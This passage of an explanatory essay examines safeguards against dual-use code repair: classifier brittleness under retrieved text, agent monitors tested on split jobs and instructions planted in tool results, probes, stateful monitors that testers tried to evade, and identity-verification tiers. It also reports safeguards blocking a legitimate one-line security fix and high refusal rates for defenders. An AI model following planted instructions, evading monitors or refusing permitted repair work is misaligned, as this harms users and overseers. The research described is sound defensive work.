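*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such extra text affects a classifier's verdict. Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's request before answering. The team added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and collected 54,179 answers from eight models. Five classifiers then judged the requests and the answers with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models instructed to act as classifiers.

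The passages did not change whether a request or an answer was harmful, so a reliable classifier would have given the same verdict each time. On average, the verdict on the request changed in 10.9% of cases and the verdict on the answer in 8.4%. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% went from right to wrong. She et al. checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand, and 64% of those had gone from right to wrong.

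Adding one passage caused most of the changes, and adding more made little further difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though for four of the five classifiers they had slightly less effect on the verdict on the answer than relevant passages did.

When the team repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, verdicts on the requests changed about as often, but only a third of those changes were mistakes. The passages seem to have pushed the classifiers towards "safe" whatever the request was, which corrects false alarms on harmless requests but makes the classifiers miss dangerous ones. A long, mostly innocent file might have the same effect on a classifier looking for one dangerous change, although She and colleagues did not test code.

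Neither of the two remedies tested worked well. Letting the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts that changed by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Instructing the classifiers to ignore the retrieved documents led all five to change fewer verdicts on answers, but only three to change fewer on requests. For requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes in four of the five classifiers.

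The second remedy, training the classifier to ignore long attachments, would be wrong for repairs in any case. A classifier can ignore an encyclopedia passage because it has no bearing on whether a request is harmful. But in a repair, the classifier needs the pasted file to find the line that the answer changed. If it ignored the file, it would be no better at finding that line than a classifier that had never received the request.

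### The same request from two people

Even a classifier that compared the two files perfectly could miss the hazard. In the earlier example of the text-cutting function, ten of the 10,000 users had pasted in the version that a popular program still runs. An exchange classifier could pick out those ten if it recognised the old code and identified the missing limit as exploitable.

Now suppose that six of the ten users maintain the program and want to protect it, while the other four want to attack it. All ten send the same file with the words "fix this code" and get the same function back. The classifier has to treat these identical exchanges alike, just as an output-only classifier has to treat identical answers alike. It can block them all, which leaves six maintainers without their repair, or pass them all, which helps four attackers. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the classifier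 will make at least four errors, however well it reads the exchange.

A company can still decide whether it would rather block some legitimate requests or answer some harmful ones, as Anthropic did when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block ambiguous security requests. Blocking makes sense when one successful attack would do far more damage than several delayed repairs, but it is harder to defend when maintainers need the repair to protect everyone who uses the program.

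Some requests contain clues about the sender. A maintainer might mention the program's release schedule, but an attacker could write the same sentence. To tell the two apart reliably, the system would need information from outside the exchange, such as proof that the user maintains the program.

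## What else would a monitor have to see and measure?

A monitor that reads both the request and the answer may still lack the file the model changed, and it can't measure how much more the change helps the user than other available tools would. It also has no record of what the model detected while working or what the same user asked in earlier conversations. Published systems supply some of this missing information, but their tests don't measure how well they handle cases where a model repairs, corrects, restores or flags content.

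### Files, tool results and earlier turns

When the teacher pastes the calendar program into a chat, the request includes the old file. Many programmers now use an *agent* instead, a model that works through a task in many steps and can open files itself. With an agent, the teacher writes only "fix the leap years". A tool returns the 1,000-line program, and the model saves a new version and replies "Done". A monitor that read only those two messages would see neither version of the file.

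Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much a monitor gains from the rest of the record. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some of the harmful ones, the user splits a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. In the others, the agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool result, such as an email.

The table compares four versions of one monitor, each allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A flag counts as "in time" if the monitor raised it between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal.

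| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Split jobs caught | Split jobs caught in time | Planted instructions caught | Planted instructions caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | That message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole record so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% | Too many false alarms | – |
| The whole record so far | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
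| Passages that a model quotes from the record | Those passages | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Access to the record helped in most cases, but what the monitor rated also mattered. The version that rated the overall intent had a false alarm rate on planted instructions that never fell below 63%, even though it had the same record as the version that rated the latest action.

The timing results are worse than the catch rates. Most mistimed flags on split jobs came too early, on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In a repair, a flag that early might fall on the old file, before the model had changed anything. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they scored. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of split jobs caught in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

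The monitor requires extra computing because it runs at least once for each of the agent's messages, and twice in the version that quotes passages. It would also interrupt harmless tasks, 1,000 of every 10,000 at a 10% false-alarm rate. More text can also make a monitor worse, as She and colleagues found when they added encyclopedia passages to requests.

One model wrote all the agents' messages in the completed transcripts and simulated the tools, so real agents may behave differently. The benchmark also counts a transcript as harmful only if the agent carries out a harmful goal. An honest repair that happened to expose a vulnerability would therefore count as harmless, and flagging it would lower a monitor's score.

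### What the user could already get

After finding the changed line, a monitor would also have to determine whether the change is dangerous. If a free scanner would report the same line, the model has only saved the user from having to run the scanner.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is an attempt to grade this kind of gain. Quartz reports that Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

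| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
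| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is public, or easy to think of |

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique found a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

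Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool can, and finding it today, when every scanner detects it. The model's output is the same in both cases, but today the capability gain is zero, so the severity is also zero. Attackers can still use Log4Shell against unpatched computers, but they don't need the model to find it.

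The overall score for "fix this code" would depend almost entirely on the first axis, capability gain. The prompt would probably score high on the other three because it works on many kinds of flaw, takes no skill with language models, and would occur to anyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so the capability gain in the Amazon test would be at or near zero. The same prompt could score much higher on a file with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find.

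The scale was made for assessing a reported jailbreak, which people can do over days. A monitor would have to judge each repair while the user waits, and would need to know what other models could find in the file being repaired. Anthropic found this out for the Amazon files by running the other models on them, but doing that for every request would be slow and expensive.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, offer a simpler calculation. They compare a strong model that has safeguards with a weak one that has none and that anyone can download. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, the uplift is

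Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If the shares are 60% and 10%, the uplift is 50 percentage points. If a new free model completes 45%, the uplift drops to 15 points, although the strong model hasn't changed.

The formula measures a model's effect across a set of tasks, so a monitor can't use it to grade a single repair. It also requires tasks that the weak model can't already do, and these are hard to produce. The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and filtered them for difficulty, for refusal by guarded models and for agreement among strong models about the answer. That left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

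The result of either method depends on who chooses the baseline, and Anthropic's draft names no independent arbiter. Outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but Anthropic reviews the submissions. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in low scores for their own models. "Widely available" is also open to interpretation, since a tool that a government can easily afford may be too expensive for a lone attacker. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary, the draft also counts a technique as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task needs. On that reading, a model could provide a gain even if slower tools would eventually find the same flaw.

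The baseline can drop within hours, when someone publishes a flaw or a patch that points to it. It also drops whenever a company releases a more capable model. If two companies release models that can find the same serious flaws, a relative scale lets each point to the other and report no capability gain, even though attackers now have two ways to find those flaws. A relative scale makes sense for judging a single company's safeguard, because blocking one model achieves little while the other is available, but it doesn't show that the two releases together were harmless.

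### What the model worked out

A model may detect a vulnerability while repairing it and still return only code. Evidence of the detection might remain in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads those numbers directly, so only someone who runs the model can use one.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. If *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is

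*pₜ* = *σ*(*W*ᵀ*ψₜ* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

A single odd token could produce a false alarm, so during training the researchers averaged the totals over the latest *M* tokens before converting them:

*z̄ₜ* = (1/*M*) Σₖ (*W*ᵀ*ψₜ*₋ₖ + *b*), with *k* running from 0 to *M* − 1.

They set *M* to 16. Suppose 15 tokens each have a total of −4 and one has a total of 10. That token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average is about −3.1, which gives about 4%. In use, the system replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

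Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with an innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that paragraph too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and almost none to those it scored as harmless.

Probes take little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

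Anthropic combined the two in a *cascade*. The probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a separate exchange classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, in a trial that didn't affect users. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 on for further checking, and the system would have refused about 50. The cascade used about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

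Paid attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The discovery rate is about 5 per million attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 28. That range includes the single exchange classifier's rate of 8.8 per million, so the test is much weaker evidence that the cascade is harder to break than that it needs less compute.

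Like the single exchange classifier, the probe learned from material about weapons, so a high score doesn't indicate that the model has detected a flaw in a file. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could pick that up. The averaging could also make corrections harder to detect. The baker's answer, "230", is only a token or two long, so any signal there could be lost among the surrounding tokens.

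A probe trained on software could also miss a vulnerability that the model removes without detecting it, for example by replacing an old function with a cleaner one. The activations might then contain no sign of the flaw, but a user could still find it by comparing the two versions.

### Memory across exchanges

If the club treasurer asks each of the ten yes-or-no questions in a separate chat, each reply reveals at most one bit, but together the replies still identify the wrong row. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier exchanges can't add up the information they reveal.

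*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that can combine evidence from many accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request looks. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on similar subjects. When a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest. For example, if the system reviews a group once its five highest scores total at least 2, five requests that score 0.5 each would trigger a review, although each alone might pass.

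The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

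Interrupting even 1.47% of harmless conversations is a serious drawback when attacks are rare. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that rate means about 400 harmless conversations are interrupted. The proportion of harmless traffic is likely to be far higher on real services, and the researchers found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as that proportion grows.

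In one part of the study that resembles repair, six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, and some presented exploit work as ordinary code review or debugging. The monitor flagged such requests more often as related ones accumulated across sessions. But those users were seeking help with a task that the monitor's rules prohibited. In an honest repair, the request may not look suspicious, and many near-zero scores still add up to a low total.

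Remembering earlier conversations also requires someone to store them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was meant to make such monitoring possible. Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations by default, but many companies in regulated industries still found it hard to use models on those terms. They had arranged *zero data retention*, under which the AI company discards each request and answer after processing it.

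Storing requests and answers creates a particular risk when the requests are for software repairs. The store holds each faulty file next to its corrected version, so a thief who copied it could compare the two and find flaws that the owners hadn't yet fixed in their running software.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 corporate customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, each customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

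Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. Each alert arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains neither requests nor answers. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also have to provide their own staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

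OpenAI previewed a similar system in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate in its own records and may share material with OpenAI to appeal.

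Keeping the content with the customer protects privacy and lets people who know the work do the review. A bank's security team can open both versions of a file and may know whether the employee who requested the repair maintains that program. An outsider who has only a category and a severity can't judge the repair. The arrangement is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the people who investigate the alert then work for the attacker.

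Separate storage may also make it harder to find patterns that span several customers. Brown and colleagues' monitor finds such patterns by comparing everyone's requests. Anthropic promises monitoring across sessions and accounts but doesn't say whether it will compare accounts belonging to different customers. Neither company's announcement gives detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders can't yet weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

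Even if a monitor keeps all its records, they won't contain an old file that the user got elsewhere and never sent to the model. The user can still compare that file with the new one.

### Tests with the same answer and different requests

A test of whether a monitor detects the difference would keep the answer the same and change only the request. For example, one user could ask for the function that cuts text to 80 characters without supplying any code, and another could paste in the popular program's flawed version. Both would receive the same function.

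An output-only classifier would be right exactly half the time on such pairs, so a better score could come only from reading the request. Testing on these pairs would separate how much reading the request helps from how much a larger classifier helps, which Anthropic's comparison of its two systems could not do.

The closest published benchmark found, by Pramod and colleagues, holds the request fixed and changes the answer. For each of 548 harmful transcripts, they made three "refusal twins", which match the original up to a chosen point, where the agent declines to continue. Kadadekar's pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request have a similar design. Such tests show whether a monitor responds to what the model does, but not whether it can recognise that the same answer is harmless after one request and dangerous after another.

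The twins still showed that these monitors were partly reacting to how harmful the subject sounded. Most of the monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step, when they should have flagged none. The monitor that rated overall intent gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10 in nearly every version tested. Reacting to the subject would be little help with a repair, where the subject usually sounds harmless.

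A benchmark of matched requests would be hard to build and maintain. Publishing real, undiscovered vulnerabilities would endanger the people who run the software, and well-known ones offer little or no capability gain. Planted flaws, like some of those in the Amazon test, avoid both problems but may be easier to find than real ones. The labels would also go out of date whenever the baseline changed.

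## Can the decision rest on who is asking?

When six maintainers and four attackers send the same file with the same words and get the same function back, a monitor that reads only the text makes at least four errors. Information about the ten users could lower that number. Suppose five of the maintainers and one attacker hold a credential, such as a verified job at a software company. A system that repairs the file only for credential holders refuses one maintainer and helps one attacker, which is two errors.

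A credential is useful to the extent that honest users are more likely than attackers to hold it. Here 5/6 of the maintainers and 1/4 of the attackers do, a ratio of about 3.3, so showing the credential raises the odds that a user is a maintainer from 6:4 to 5:1. Owning a passport would hardly change the odds, because most people in both groups could get one. Asking to see it helps mainly because attackers are less willing to show theirs to a company that could ban or report them.

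### Matching credentials to risk

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes basing the decision on both credentials and content. A credential that someone else has confirmed is harder to fake than a purpose stated in the request.

The company would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publish the credential each requires. A classifier would then assign the model's answer to a category, and the system would check whether the user has the matching credential. Harmless answers would need no credential, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

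Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would be open to all. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and security work beyond the most basic textbooks would require a work email address and confirmation from an authorised person at the user's institution, both checked by an outside company. If the classifier placed an answer in the restricted category with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal naming the missing credential. In borderline cases the model would continue answering, and the system would log the exchange for later review. Verified users would get their answers with logging in the background.

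For repairs, a classifier that sees only the corrected file will probably label it general programming, so the system will never ask for a credential. Asking for a security credential is also a problem, because it would reveal that the file has a serious flaw, much as the auditor's refusal revealed Carla's salary.

A more speculative part of Wybitul's proposal, which might help with detection, is to build the classifier into the model using a training method called *gradient routing*. A small module inside the model would learn only from examples in one risk category, and a gate would learn to switch the module on whenever the model needed that knowledge. Software outside the model would stop the answer if the gate opened for a user who lacked the credential. Because the model processes the request as well as producing the answer, a gate for security knowledge might open while the model was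 working out what was wrong with the file, even if the finished file looked ordinary.

Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but the gated design remains theoretical. Wybitul reports no experiment with it and says it still needs to be tested in large models. Developers would also have to choose the risk categories before the model's initial training.

### Anthropic's tiers for security work

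Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the security safeguards on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. The program had one level of access, which did not include Mythos, until new rules introduced three levels on 6 October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
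| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual must present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants need evidence of their work, such as an industry accreditation or recognised certificates held by their testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

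No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Requests that state a malicious intent are also off limits to everyone. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. The programme doesn't change the biology safeguards.

Reviewing code and patching known issues don't require approval. The doubtful case is again a difficult flaw that nobody has identified yet, and Defense Access seems like the natural tier for it. Open-source maintainers can apply as individuals, so all six in the example could. Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other people's software, can also apply, so the credential doesn't show that its holder is responsible for the file.

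Companies can also get some of Mythos's help without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run the scans in Claude Security, a tool for customers on its Enterprise plan. The tool returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic says the tool scans code that the customer owns, but doesn't say how it confirms ownership.

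### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* that the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures are targets, not counts of approvals. Neither company's rules include the share of applicants accepted.

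The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for organisations that also run break-in tests or develop exploits. Under the rules OpenAI had in force in November, individuals could apply only for Blue. They had to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much difference the tiers make. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

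| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. Checking a user's identity and switching off a classifier accomplishes little if the model still refuses, so OpenAI trained a separate model. However, the test covered work that Blue isn't meant for, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary repairs Blue unblocks, which would matter more to a maintainer.

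Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an independent maintainer can get looser safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 but not on OpenAI's flagship.

### Biology

Access for biologists depends more on institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

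Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a check on the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory, who can add the other researchers to a team plan once Anthropic has verified them. Researchers can separately apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. These arrangements give scientists more use of Claude, but they don't replace the separate approval that professional biologists need for a less restricted model.

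Relying on the requester's institution makes some sense when the request is to correct a procedure. A laboratory's safety controls are better evidence that the corrected procedure will stay under supervision than a passport is. But a scientist without an institution can't offer comparable evidence.

### Delay, passports and stored conversations

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry opinion post by a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. An attacker in the same position would already have known about the flaw, so stopping the repair withheld the part that a defender needed.

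The engineer objected to the verification programme because it meant waiting several business days, handing over a passport and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

The wait may be shorter than that. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and a security researcher reports instant approval from Anthropic in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. But a maintainer who applied only on hearing of an urgent flaw might still get access too late. The public exploit for the React flaw of December 2025 appeared in less than two days.

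The post is partly wrong about data retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should eventually let others store the data in their own cloud. Everyone else in the programme has to let Anthropic keep their conversations so that it can monitor for misuse. This is a real drawback for developers whose code is confidential, but without monitoring, Anthropic would know only who the users were on the day they applied.

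The complaint about passports is harder to answer. A company can't stop a banned user from returning under another name unless it knows who its users are, so the method requires some loss of privacy. Someone who maintains software under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity to Anthropic to use the programme.

### Who is left out

The engineer's frustration is fairly common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

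Katie Moussouris made the broader case in a Luta Security opinion post in July, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that the organisations most in need of AI's help would be the most exposed, since most of them would never qualify for Mythos. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders, and she called for broad access as fast as possible.

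Anthropic's October rules partly address this by letting individuals with a paid plan apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can supply recent evidence of its work. The largest remaining gap is for independent researchers who develop exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers this work.

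Passing an identity check isn't always enough, either. The researcher on OpenAI's forum, who works for a large company, wanted access for personal research and was rejected despite passing the check. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a bug.

Organisations that can't qualify for access to such models, or don't want to run them themselves, can hire a security company to use the models on their behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which companies including Accenture and CrowdStrike do this. The security company keeps control of access and agrees the limits of the work with the customer. This suits a hospital better than a volunteer who has no budget to hire a company.

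Some funding is available for people who can't pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but it is starting with a few large grants, so many small projects will have to wait.

### Stolen and misused credentials

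An attacker who can't get approval may steal an approved user's account. If each of *n* accounts has an independent chance *p* of being stolen in a year, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* were 0.1% (an invented figure), this would be about 7% for 75 accounts and 63% for 1,000. That is a reason to limit the number of users, as Anthropic does in its two higher tiers. But the limits apply to each organisation, so a programme with 100 Red Team organisations, each with the full 75 accounts, would almost certainly lose at least one of its 7,500 accounts.

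Both companies therefore try to make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI's physical keys prevent an attacker from signing in with only a stolen password. Anthropic requires users to replace *API keys*, the passwords that let a program use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer permit long-lived keys and will require a sign-in method that fake login pages can't capture.

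These measures don't stop an approved user who turns malicious. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation, but it may not see one in a repair that looks honest.

### Models without checks

Both opinion posts point out that attackers can use models that check nobody's identity. In the engineer's case, the defender used one too. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and verified the repair. If such a model could do the whole job, Claude's block prevented very little and delayed the owner.

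The objection is weaker for harder work, such as building exploits. In the *CyberBinGym* test, the downloadable Kimi K3 failed at this every time, while GPT-5.6 sometimes succeeded. An identity check can restrict access to that ability until downloadable models catch up. Companies that use such checks would have to keep moving ordinary repairs out of the restricted categories, because otherwise they would mostly be checking the identities of honest people.

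### Proof of authority over the file

The application requires a passport, but the engineer could have proved control of the product instead. Proof of control would often be better evidence, because the danger of sharing a repair depends on whether the recipient is responsible for the software.

Both companies already make authority a condition of use. OpenAI requires Daybreak requests to concern systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These conditions mostly rely on the user's word, and neither company's published rules describe checking whether the user has authority over a particular file before the model repairs it.

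OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a new security model on 5 November, says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This may keep an agent from straying into the wrong system, but a dishonest user can set a scope that includes somebody else's system.

The closest thing to a published scheme is Anthropic's check on cloud accounts. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider must run a command that proves they administer the account. A similar check could work for software. The AI company would send the user a random string to publish in the program's official repository, where the project keeps its code. Website owners already prove control of a web address in a similar way when they apply for a security certificate.

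For the popular program in the example, this would distinguish between the ten users better than checking their passports. All ten can copy the file, but only maintainers can change the official version, so an attacker would first have to steal a maintainer's login. The maintainers wouldn't need to reveal their names.

But the check would turn away many people with good reasons to ask. A company that runs the program may want to fix its own copy before the official patch arrives, and a first-time contributor can't yet change the repository. Accepting proof of control over a copy wouldn't solve this, because anyone can make a copy, and a flaw found in one is in all the others. A maintainer could also use the repair to attack people who haven't updated.

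Outside software, authority is sometimes easier to define and sometimes hardly applies. A court testing the redaction in its own ruling could prove that it issued the ruling. Journalists and historians usually have no authority over the documents they study. Nobody has authority over a standard laboratory method, so a biologist would instead have to prove permission to do the experiment, for example from the institution's safety committee.
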